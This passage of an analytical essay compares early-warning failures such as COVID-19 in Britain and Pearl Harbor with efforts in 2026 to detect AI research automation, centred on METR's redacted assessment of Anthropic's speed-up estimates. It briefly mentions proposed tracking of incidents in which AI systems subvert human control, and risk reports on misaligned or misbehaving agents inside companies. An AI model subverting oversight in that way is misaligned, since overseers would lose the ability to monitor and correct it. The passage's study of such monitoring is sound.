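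The number closely matches a 2021 model by Edward Knock and colleagues at Imperial College, which estimated 25,600 deaths with a lockdown a week earlier, instead of 48,600. The range for the lower figure was 15,900 to 38,400, or about 10,000 to 33,000 deaths avoided. As a rough check, the formula implies that locking down a week earlier would have cut infections by about 80% if they had still been doubling every three days between 16 and 23 March. A cut of 48% corresponds to a doubling time of more than seven days, which makes sense only if the voluntary measures were already slowing the epidemic.

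Some critics go further. Simon Wood, a statistician at the University of Edinburgh, worked backwards from daily deaths and concluded that the number of new fatal infections was probably falling before 23 March. If so, the order to stay at home did less than the model assumes. Others point to Sweden, which never ordered people to stay at home. By July 2020 it had fewer deaths per head than Britain, although it had about ten times as many as Norway.

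These criticisms weaken the case for compulsion more than the case for speed. If advice alone had made the epidemic shrink, the same advice a week earlier would also have saved many lives. The Inquiry partly agrees, since it thinks the lockdown might have been shorter or unnecessary if the advisory restrictions had come sooner. But that claim is a judgement about what people would have done, and it has less evidence behind it than the figure of 23,000. The Inquiry rejects the view that the lockdown itself was a mistake, because by then all four governments of the United Kingdom had clear advice that the alternative was an unacceptable loss of life. Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry* reports the Inquiry's finding that a lockdown was already unavoidable by the time anyone first considered one.

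Some of the deaths might only have moved to the following winter, but a lack of immunity would not have caused many of these later deaths. A national survey found antibodies in about 6% of adults in England that summer, so the first wave had left nearly everyone susceptible anyway, and vaccination began in December.

### Taiwan and South Korea

At about three in the morning on 31 December, Lo Yi-chun, the deputy head of Taiwan's disease control agency, saw a post on a Taiwanese internet forum relaying warnings from doctors in Wuhan about a disease like SARS. His agency wrote to the Chinese authorities and the World Health Organization (WHO) for information. The same day, health officers began boarding direct flights from Wuhan to examine the passengers.

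Taiwan could act on evidence as weak as a forum post because checking a few flights took little effort. The American air force could likewise set a low threshold for investigating radioactive alerts, and it investigated 111 of them before finding the Soviet bomb. Taiwan took more burdensome steps later. It opened its epidemic command centre on 20 January, a day before its first confirmed case, banned the export of surgical masks on 24 January, and barred residents of mainland China from entering on 6 February.

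South Korea started screening arrivals from Wuhan on 3 January. On 27 January, when the country had four confirmed cases, officials called representatives of about twenty medical companies to a meeting at Seoul's main railway station and asked them to develop a test. Officials approved the first test on 4 February.

| | Taiwan | South Korea | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| First checks on arrivals from Wuhan | 31 December | 3 January | 22 January |
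| First confirmed case | 21 January | 20 January | 31 January |
| National order to stay at home | None | None | 23 March |
| COVID-19 deaths by the end of 2020 | 7 | About 900 | More than 70,000 |

Earlier failures had prepared both countries. In 2003 SARS, another coronavirus, caused 346 cases in Taiwan, and officials sealed a Taipei hospital with hundreds of staff and patients inside. The government built a permanent command centre afterwards, and Chen Chien-jen, the epidemiologist who had dealt with the aftermath as health minister, was vice-president in 2020. In 2015 a returning traveller brought MERS, also a coronavirus, to South Korea. It infected 186 people, mostly through hospitals whose names the government at first kept secret, and killed 38. Parliament then gave health officials the power to trace patients through phone and card records, and the government set up an emergency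 procedure for approving new tests. On 17 December 2019, two weeks before the news from Wuhan, Korean disease experts rehearsed their response to an unknown pneumonia in a family returning from China.

South Korea's recognition of the threat was far from perfect. On 13 February President Moon Jae-in said the outbreak would soon be over. Five days later officials found a case in a religious congregation in Daegu, and by the end of the month the country was confirming more than 900 cases a day. Because the tests already existed, officials could find and isolate infected people.

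The comparison with Britain has limits. Taiwan is an island and South Korea's only land border is closed, whereas Britain had heavy traffic with Italy, France and Spain just as their epidemics took off. Many people in Taipei and Seoul were already used to wearing masks, and the British public might not have accepted the Korean use of phone records. Early success also didn't guarantee lasting protection. More than 14,000 people with COVID-19 died in Taiwan in 2022, after the Omicron variant arrived, many of them old and unvaccinated.

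### Seeing and not acting

The WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January, when there were fewer than 100 known cases and no deaths outside China. In May 2021 the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, convened by the WHO's director-general and led by Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, judged that the declaration could have come a week earlier. It also found that an earlier declaration would have made little difference unless governments had responded to it. Most governments waited to see what would happen, and the panel called February 2020 "a lost month".

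That verdict combines two failures that need different remedies. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the policy would have been sensible if the officials' figures had been right. If so, they failed to see the danger, and better data would have helped. If not, they saw the danger and failed to act.

Britain's delay was partly a failure to see the threat and partly a failure to act on it. Officials thought infections were doubling every six or seven days, which gave them a defensible reason to wait until mid-March, so much of the delay up to then came from not seeing how fast the virus was spreading. But they had a written worst case of more than 500,000 deaths in February and did little in response. Prime Minister Boris Johnson did not chair the government's emergency committee until 2 March. Expanding testing and tracing would have been worthwhile on any of the estimates, because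 it cost little compared with what it might prevent. After 13 March, the government took ten more days to order a lockdown. At the faster growth rate, infections would have multiplied tenfold in that time if the advice of 16 March had changed nothing.

In the ministers' defence, a reasonable worst case is not a forecast, and nobody seems to have given them a firm probability for it. A worst-case death toll without a probability is about as hard to act on as the "low" probability of war that Israeli ministers heard in 1973.

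### Alarms that looked excessive

In early 2020, several prominent scholars thought the public was too frightened. On 28 February the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, an authority on how people misjudge risk, blamed the fear on people's tendency to ignore how unlikely a bad outcome is. On 17 March John Ioannidis, an epidemiologist at Stanford, argued in the medical news site STAT that governments were taking drastic measures without reliable data. He calculated that if 1% of Americans caught the virus and 0.3% of those died, there would be about 10,000 deaths. US deaths passed that number in early April. He was right that reliable data were missing, and the share of infected people who died did turn out to vary a good deal between places. But his assumption that only 1% would catch the virus was weak, because an epidemic that keeps doubling soon passes 1%.

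Sceptics could also cite earlier alarms. In January 1976 soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, fell ill with influenza, and on 4 February one of them died. The virus came from pigs and resembled the one scientists believed had caused the 1918 pandemic. Blood tests suggested about 230 soldiers had caught it. David Sencer, who ran the federal disease control agency, recommended vaccinating the entire country, and on 24 March President Ford announced that he would ask Congress for $135 million for the vaccinations.

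The virus never spread beyond the base. Vaccination began on 1 October and reached more than 40 million Americans. Officials stopped the programme in December because the vaccine appeared to cause Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis, in roughly one recipient in 100,000, and Sencer lost his job.

Given what he knew in March, Sencer was right to prepare. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who studied the affair for the government in 1978, criticized how the decision was made. Nobody had asked the experts for a probability, and those Neustadt and Fineberg later questioned gave figures from about 2% to 20%. Officials had also treated making the vaccine and injecting it as one decision, although a needless injection can do harm while a needless stockpile only wastes money. Russell Alexander, a member of the advisory committee, had asked what evidence would make officials change course,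 and got no real answer.

By the growth formula, 230 infections in early February, doubling every five days, would have become almost a million by early April. Two months without a case outside Fort Dix was therefore strong evidence that the virus was not spreading like a pandemic. It was not conclusive, because influenza often fades in summer, and in 1918 a fairly mild spring wave had come before the deadly one in autumn. But it was a good reason to keep the vaccine in storage.

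In July 2009 Britain's chief medical officer said a new swine flu could kill 65,000 people in the worst case, and it eventually killed 457. Johnson told the Inquiry in December 2023 that when he read about a pandemic coming out of Asia, he thought he had heard it before. SARS may have had the same effect, since Britain had four probable cases and no deaths.

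## What can be seen of AI research automation in 2026

In early 2020 the official COVID-19 case counts were late and incomplete, but anyone could read them and correct for the delay. A handful of companies hold most of the comparable figures on AI research automation. By early November 2026 outsiders had the companies' announcements, the test scores of released models, and one detailed assessment of Anthropic. Anthropic had removed most of the best evidence from that assessment before publication.

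### The indicators researchers asked for

In March 2026, Chan, Padarath and colleagues proposed a set of measures in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*. Most existing data come from capability benchmarks, standard tests of what a model can do. The researchers doubted that benchmark scores reflect how much of its research a company has automated. The scores also cannot show whether automation speeds up capabilities work more than safety work, or whether people can still oversee research as it moves faster. The proposed measures include the share of research spending that goes to capital, how researchers divide their time, and incidents in which AI systems subvert human control.

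To help detect the onset of research automation, Chan and colleagues recommended in September that companies report how much of their research is automated, for example the fraction of research contributions that AI systems produce. They also recommended reporting how fast research is progressing, for example through improvements in algorithmic efficiency (how little computing a model needs to reach a given level of performance), and wanted to know how companies divide research spending among people, computing for experiments, and computing for the AI systems that do research.

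| Indicator | What a rise would suggest | Who holds it | What outsiders had by early November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of research done by AI | Automation is spreading | The companies | A figure from Anthropic, and general statements from OpenAI and Google |
| Algorithmic efficiency | Research itself is going faster | The companies, for their newest models | An outside evaluator's conclusions about Anthropic, without the estimates |
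| Share of spending on computing | AI is replacing staff | The companies | No breakdown in the Anthropic assessment |
| Researchers' time spent supervising AI | People are moving from doing to checking | The companies | Interviews and staff surveys |
| Benchmark scores | Models are improving faster | Anyone, for released models; the companies, for the rest | Public scores, and an index that includes unreleased Anthropic models |
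| Subversion incidents | Oversight is weakening | The companies | The incidents they disclose |

The spending split is ambiguous by itself, because a company will spend relatively more on computing if it runs many AI researchers, but also if it trains a bigger model. Economists want the split mainly to estimate the returns to research effort, usually written r. Roughly, r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. If AI did all the research, progress would speed up if r were above 1, continue at the same rate if r were 1, and slow down if r were below 1. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields, but these are very uncertain, and better spending data would reduce the uncertainty.

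### What the companies have published

Anthropic has published the most numbers on AI research automation. According to Chan and colleagues, the company reports that AI wrote a low single-digit percentage of its approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. It also reports that the share of its research and development work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

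The statements that Chan and colleagues quote from OpenAI and Google are much vaguer. OpenAI says it uses AI assistance in "practically all parts of the company", and Google says it uses AI in almost all work that involves code, technical design or research ideas. Both statements would still be true if the amount of automation doubled. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI says it is "making strong progress" towards its goal of an AI researcher by March 2028. Chan and colleagues add that OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some of the company's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days.

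The share of code written by AI is a poor guide to the speed of research, because a company could have AI write nearly all its code and still wait just as long for experiments to finish. The amount of code is a little more informative. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day into its shared code base as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) estimated what this might mean for a researcher's total output. Kwa works at METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models.

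Coding is only part of a researcher's job, so eight times as much code produces less than eight times as much research. In a simple model where researchers always spend the same share of their time on coding, and their output depends on both the code and their other work, eight times the code multiplies output by 8 to the power of the coding share. The gain is about 1.7 times if coding is a quarter of the job, 2 times if it is a third, and 2.8 times if it is half. Every model that Kwa tried gave a gain above 2. But he assumed that lines of code are as good as before and no wordier, which is doubtful now that code has become so easy to write. He says that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion, and that Claude, Anthropic's own model, checked the mathematics but no second person did.

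### Evidence from outside the companies

Outsiders can gather some evidence without access to an AI company. In August, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had raised the rate of discovery. A company can't easily inflate these records, but they cover only what people publish, and a company that finds a better way to train models has good reason to keep it secret. The rate can also rise simply because more people are searching.

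Revenue is another public indicator, since customers should pay more for more useful models. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) reports that the combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic 10-fold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic became a larger part of it, which need not mean that either company's growth sped up.

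A made-up example shows how strong this effect is. Suppose one company has revenue of 10 and grows 3.5-fold every year, and another has revenue of 1 and grows 10-fold. Their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, although neither company's growth has sped up. Todd thought the crucial question was whether Anthropic could keep up its growth rate once it made up most of the total.

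### METR's criticism in May

In a Risk Report of February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR reviewed the argument in May and concluded that the report's evidence did not adequately support it.

Much of the criticism concerned a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. The reviewers thought it provided little evidence about the level of risk because the sample was small and the questions were coarse and poorly framed. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also noted that Anthropic relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including internal tests of research ability and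 internal monitoring for signs of acceleration.

The objection most relevant to onset was that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of it. A company that watches only for full automation will report that nothing has happened as long as people still do some of the work, even if the pace of progress has doubled.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do research in the key fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating any of them. So Anthropic's conclusion was probably right, but readers could not have confirmed it from the report.

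### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic then gave METR access to much more information. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied Anthropic's internal data and held about 15 interviews with Anthropic staff. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November.

METR's evaluators saw test scores for unreleased models, measures of algorithmic efficiency and training compute, headcounts, spending on AI agents, and staff surveys. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information as too sensitive. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself and was not given the chance. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Anthropic models for free for the work.

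Most of the team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic's models were probably getting better at well-specified tasks at roughly double their earlier pace, which the team measured between March 2024 and October 2025. Well-specified tasks, such as coding problems with tests, have a clear goal and a result that someone can check.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before.

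These figures come with three different ranges, which the press has sometimes confused. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR's conclusions at length, but its summary calls the range from 1.3 to 3 a confidence interval. The range is a judgement by the evaluators, who wrote that they "would not be surprised" if the true rate were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the old one.

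| Range | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 1.5 to 2.8 | The 95% confidence interval for the figure of 1.9, which allows only for uncertainty in each model's score |
| 1.1 to 2.9 | The estimates that result from other reasonable ways of analysing the same scores |
| 1.3 to 3 | The evaluators' overall judgement, which also draws on evidence that the public can't see |

The second row matters more than the confidence interval because turning test results into an index requires an assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, and Brinsa reports that most of METR's alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. An estimate of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration, while 2.9 would mean almost three years of progress in one year. The index does not show which is closer to the truth, so METR's estimate of "about twice" depends partly on evidence that Anthropic removed.

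**Including other developers.** When METR used models from all developers, its estimate fell to 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), an unsigned summary. METR offered two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures might be too low, in which case part of its apparent speed-up may not be real. Or Anthropic might tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case its own scores may be the better guide. The first explanation favors the 1.4 estimate, which means about 17 months of progress in a year, and the second favors 1.9, which means about 23.

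The choice of baseline raises a similar doubt. If Anthropic was unusually slow before October 2025, a return to its normal pace would look like acceleration. Models are also approaching full marks on the benchmarks in the index, which leaves less room for a better model to score higher.

**Including unreleased models.** Anthropic had given a figure of 1.7 in the system card for its model Haiku 5.5, the document that describes the model's tests and risks. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR got 1.9 mainly because it had newer data. Three unreleased models, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, had finished training in July, August–September and September–October.

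METR dated each model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it. This is a sensible choice for studying onset, because a model can start speeding up research that day, whether or not it is ever released to the public. Outsiders miss much of this. thezvi accepts that someone who looked only at public models could reasonably have seen a single jump, at Mythos, and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. The new models made a lasting change in that rate look more likely than a single jump, though a few months of scores is a short record to judge from.

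### How much of the speed-up came from AI

Progress can speed up for ordinary reasons, such as more computing power or more staff. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. It thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025.

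The interviews support the 80% estimate but can't establish it. One researcher told the evaluators that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. According to Brinsa, another said hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share. No comparison is available with a similar company that kept AI out of its research. The estimate is therefore an informed opinion, and anyone quoting it should say so.

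AI still helped mostly by assisting people. The evaluators heard that it could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it might soon.

METR also looked for bottlenecks that could stop the acceleration. It saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing or data over the next 12 months, but its understanding changed several times as it got more information, and it was not confident in the result. Chan and colleagues had found the public evidence on bottlenecks mixed. Researchers may run short of computing if experiments need more of it as models grow. Training runs can take three months or more, and AI researchers that think faster don't directly shorten them. After 2028, internet text is on course to grow too slowly to sustain current progress, though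 models now learn partly from problems whose answers a computer can check. METR's finding covers only one year and one company, so it does not conflict with these longer-term doubts.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and described its aim as "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The full version ran to about 100 pages. Bot Mutiny lists what the evaluators saw but could not describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Algorithmic progress is one of the two things Chan and colleagues most wanted for detecting onset. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

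Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions on the day of publication. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints his post. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and might show others how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR.

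His argument is plausible, but it would always justify hiding the best evidence, because the causes of a speed-up are what a rival would want to copy. Outsiders also can't infer much from the redactions. Flerov could deduce a secret bomb project from missing physics papers because physicists normally published their work, but an AI company would hide its training methods whether or not they had doubled the speed of its research.

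The evaluators' independence also has limits. METR relies on donations and does not accept payment from the companies it evaluates, but it needs their permission to look inside. It said that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect its future access. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this member's work. Midway through the evaluation, Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divides computing between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion. That check would have helped answer the question Chan, Padarath and colleagues raised in March, whether automation helps capabilities more than safety.

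### A factor of two

The size of the speed-up also matters to Anthropic because its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for dealing with dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. In the public version of its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but put the gain at less than twofold.

The private version was less certain, according to Brinsa. Anthropic's central estimate was a speed-up of just below two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From the figures in the private version, the evaluators calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. They thought Anthropic would have informed readers better by describing the speed-up as roughly twofold.

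The public sentence was defensible, since 1.97 is less than 2. But its readers could not have known how close the estimate was, or that Anthropic thought the true figure might be 2 or more. Ministers had the same difficulty in 1973 with intelligence estimates of "low". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), also published on 5 November, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. However, it considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

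In late September, according to thezvi, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave an estimate of at least 1.5. That is compatible with "about 2", which is also compatible with "not yet 2". If the estimate is uncertain by a factor of about one and a half in each direction, people will argue over whether a sharp threshold at 2 has been crossed, whichever side the central figure falls on.

It is also unclear whether all of the acceleration should count or only the part due to AI. If progress has doubled and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the rate to about 1.8 times its old level. If progress has tripled, the figure is 2.6, and if it has risen only 1.3-fold, it is about 1.2. Two people could therefore accept the same estimates and disagree about whether Anthropic has reached a factor of two. They might also disagree about how long the faster rate has to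 last before it counts.

### Why the measures disagree

The published estimates of the speed-up run from 1.4 to 12, but they do not all measure the same thing.

| Where the estimate comes from | What it measures | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| System card for Mythos Preview | Staff productivity with the model | 4 |
| Kwa, July 2026 | A researcher's total output, from the amount of code | More than 2 |
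| Anthropic's public Risk Report, August 2026 | Effect of AI on the speed of research | Less than 2 |
| System card for Haiku 5.5 | Growth of Anthropic's benchmark index | About 1.7 |
| METR, November 2026 | Growth of the same index, with newer models | 1.9 |
| METR, November 2026 | Growth when all developers count | 1.4 |
| Slack polls at Anthropic, October 2026 | Staff's own productivity with the best internal model | About 12 |

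The figure of 12 is probably the least informative, though it looks the most alarming. It comes from informal polls in which employees reacted to a message with an emoji. The Indian Express reports that it is double the figure staff gave a few months earlier for the model Claude Mythos 5. Infobae notes that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into answering and one person's gain is not the same as the company's gain.

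Even if every answer in the polls was honest and accurate, research might be going only about twice as fast. Suppose AI makes a person 12 times faster at some tasks and doesn't speed up others, such as waiting for a training run or deciding what to try next. If the tasks it speeds up used to take just over half of the time needed to make progress, the whole process would go about 1.9 times as fast. If they used to take 90%, it would go almost six times as fast. As AI speeds up those tasks, the others soon take up most of the remaining time, so a jump from 6 to 12 in the polls might correspond to a small change in the pace of research.

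People also answer a question about speed differently from one about value. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, including 87 software engineers and 71 researchers, and tried to measure how much more value they created with AI. Asking how long the same tasks would have taken without AI can give a different answer, because AI changes which tasks people take on. A researcher might have AI build an interactive display of some data in ten minutes that would have taken two days by hand. The speed-up is enormous, but the researcher would never have spent two days on the display, so it may be worth an hour's work.

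Anthropic's earlier claim about Mythos Preview was similarly vague. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers what a fourfold gain could mean. On one simple reading, the AI helps Anthropic as much as if every technical employee did four hours' work in each hour without tiring. According to the post's title, that would be reason to expect much faster progress. The same comparison is a useful test of any such claim, since few people who say they are 12 times as productive would accept that their team of ten now does the work of 120.

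The benchmark index avoids these problems because it measures the models rather than the staff's impressions. But it tests well-specified tasks, which differ from research. Training works best where a computer can check the answer, so the scores may overstate how much models have improved at choosing a research direction, which nobody can grade quickly. The scores may also understate future progress if companies automate more of their research. Infobae lists both possibilities among METR's caveats.

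The rest of the difference comes from timing, since Anthropic's 1.7 and METR's 1.9 are calculated from the same index with different models included. When a rate is rising, a figure that leaves out the latest few months tends to be too low, as it was for British infections in March 2020. Correcting for the missing months was easier then because infections double at a fairly regular rate, whereas nobody has a comparable formula for the next unreleased model.

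### How observers read it

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read her colleagues' assessment alongside Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company seemed to have already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold. thezvi, who quotes her, was not surprised. He thinks the companies had been saying as much for months, and that METR's result puts progress several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of automated AI research. He says AI systems could, by a naive extrapolation, be less than a year from designing their own successors without human help.

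Others were more cautious. The evaluators disagreed among themselves, and according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, the redactions also limited how precisely they could state their estimates. Brinsa accepts that Anthropic has sped up but is more concerned that the public was given the conclusion without the evidence. The figure of 1.4 for all developers is the best reason for doubt. If the industry has accelerated much less than Anthropic, some of Anthropic's gain may come from catching up, or from the choice of starting date.

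thezvi writes that the assessment moved many people towards shorter timelines, and that METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration. He made only minor changes to his own views because he had made the major ones earlier. He also cites a researcher who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. METR said that a speed-up as low as 1.3 would not surprise it, so the assessment makes this forecast look too low but does not refute it. Most of the revisions are harder to judge because they don't specify dates.

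Benjamin Todd extrapolated from Anthropic's own data on the share of work that AI leads. He expected Claude to be leading the company's internal research by mid-2027 and thought near-full automation plausible by the end of that year. He noted that this forecast agreed with those from other methods.

The two published endpoints, 1% in March and 26% in August, are consistent with very different forecasts. On a straight line, the share would reach half in late January 2027 and 100% that November. Automation might instead follow an S-shaped curve, which starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. If the odds that AI does a given piece of work kept doubling about once a month, as they did between March and August, the share would reach half by early October 2026 and 95% by February 2027. It could also stall well below 100% if the remaining work is much harder. Each new month of data will make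 the series more useful, provided Anthropic keeps publishing it and doesn't change how it rates the work.

The companies' incentives make their future figures harder to interpret. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public later in November, and investors may like to hear that its models are improving quickly. Admitting that it had crossed its own threshold could bring calls for costly precautions, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the industry in September to slow down. So the company had reasons both to overstate and to understate the speed-up, and an outsider can't tell which would prevail.

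McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that "AI is speeding up our research, but it's hard to say exactly how much". He promised that in the coming weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of how fast its AI is progressing, including where it stands relative to the Responsible Scaling Policy.

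## Which historical lessons apply to AI research automation

In 2026 commentators compared AI research automation with the summer before 9/11, the Manhattan Project and the first weeks of COVID-19. Such a comparison is useful if the reason the old lesson was true also holds for AI. One lesson of Pearl Harbor, for example, is to share intelligence with commanders, because Admiral Kimmel was not sent the Purple decrypts. That lesson doesn't help a government that has no such intelligence to share. The table applies this test to seven lessons from the earlier cases.

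| Lesson | What it depended on | Does that hold for AI research automation? |
|---|---|---|
| Signals drown in noise | Officials already held evidence that pointed to the attack | Partly. The public evidence is noisy, but the most telling evidence stays inside the companies |
| People ignore alarms after false ones | The earlier alarms had dates, so everyone saw them fail | Partly. Some old AI forecasts failed visibly, but most current warnings have no date |
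| Silence can inform | The silent party normally spoke | Rarely, because AI companies were already secretive about their methods |
| Officials and researchers must talk | Researchers knew the facts and had no stake in them | Weakly. The people who know most work for the companies |
| Fear inflates rivals | Analysts filled gaps with the worst case, and some of them gained from it | Yes |
| Build detectors before they are needed | The event left a trace that nobody could contain | Half. Governments can build early, but there is no such trace |
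| Data lag growth | Growth was fast compared with the delay in the data | Yes, and more so if progress speeds up |

### Noise, false alarms and silence

Wohlstetter thought that the signals of 1941 were in the files but lost among other signals. Some of the evidence on AI is also available but easy to miss. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported the company's eightfold rise in code and warned that the figure was "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Kwa still inferred from it that researchers' output had more than doubled. Careful reading can help in interpreting such a figure.

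Outsiders lack some of the evidence they would need to recognize the acceleration. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom thezvi quotes, pointed out that it is visible only to someone who counts models the companies have not released. For an outsider, then, Kahn's account of Pearl Harbor fits better than Wohlstetter's, because the problem lies in collecting evidence and better analysis wouldn't solve it.

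In 1941 the Japanese navy had chosen a target and a date, so one decrypt could have revealed both. AI companies announce their plans, and OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028. But even perfect intelligence collection could not reveal whether the research will work, because the companies don't know either.

Their position is closer to that of the physicists of January 1939, who needed to measure how many neutrons a fission releases. The comparable number for AI is r, the returns to research effort, which must stay above 1 for progress to speed up after full automation. Chan and colleagues give 90% ranges for three subfields: 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2. Two of these ranges include values below 1, so the data don't rule out that progress would fade. Fermi and Szilard had their answer in about two months. Measuring r will take longer, because it can change as research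 advances. The estimates also come from years when computing power grew along with research effort, which biases them upwards, while other flaws bias them downwards.

False alarms can make people ignore a true one only if they remember a definite failure, as Israeli leaders remembered May 1973. The history of AI includes several such failures. In 1965 the computer scientist Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse, then released it nine months later after seeing no strong evidence of misuse.

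None of these alarms concerned the speed of AI research, and most warnings about that have no date. An undated warning can't be shown to be wrong, so the speaker loses less credibility than Elazar did over the alert of May 1973. But the speaker can't gain credibility from it either, and Nimitz trusted his codebreakers partly because they had just been right about the Coral Sea. A few people have now made dated forecasts. In August, Garton Ash (2026) reported in *History of the Present* that Jen Easterly, a former head of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, expected a very significant event affecting critical infrastructure within four to six months. That period ends by about February 2027.

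A harder problem is the missing base rate. The imaginary warning office could calculate how likely an alarm was to be correct because attacks came in 1 week out of 100. AI systems have never taken over AI research, so there are no past cases to count, and people estimate the probability of an explosion by choosing a comparison. Chan and colleagues mention that better chips already help engineers to design better chips. That loop has run for decades without an explosion, so someone who starts from it will think an explosion unlikely. Someone who starts from the many tasks that AI first assisted with and then did alone will think one much more likely. Garton Ash quotes Hinton as giving a 50% probability of human extinction "because I haven't got a clue how to estimate the real number", so the figure should be treated only as an admission of ignorance.

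The alarm rule still gives some guidance because it weighs the probability of harm against the burden of acting and the harm that acting could prevent. If the burden of a reporting requirement is a thousandth of the harm it could prevent, the requirement is worthwhile at any probability above about 0.1%, and nearly everyone's guess is higher than that. Halting a company's research is so burdensome that the decision depends heavily on the probability, which nobody knows.

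Flerov could learn something from physicists' silence about fission because they had published about a hundred papers on it in the first year after its discovery. Leading AI companies had become much more secretive by March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 without disclosing its size or how it was trained, so their silence about methods now reveals little. A gap in data they usually publish would reveal more. For example, Anthropic has published the share of its research that AI does under light supervision. If it stopped updating that figure but kept publishing others, readers could reasonably suspect that the number had become awkward. Compulsory reporting would create more regular disclosures, which would make gaps easier to notice.

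The information a company withholds may also be a weak signal. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models to assess the risk of misaligned AI agents inside the companies. METR stated in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that, apart from exceptions it noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to the conclusions. In the autumn, however, Anthropic removed most of what METR had found useful about the acceleration of its research. Apparently the company thinks a rival would gain more from knowing why its research sped up than from knowing how its agents misbehave.

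### Who knows, and who gains

Langan Riekhof and Lin wanted officials to talk more often to researchers, who had seen DeepSeek coming. Officials could have asked plenty of independent researchers about DeepSeek because anyone could read the company's papers, but the people who know most about research automation work for the AI companies and often own shares in them. Anthropic is about to sell shares to the public in an offering that could be the biggest ever, according to Scripps News.

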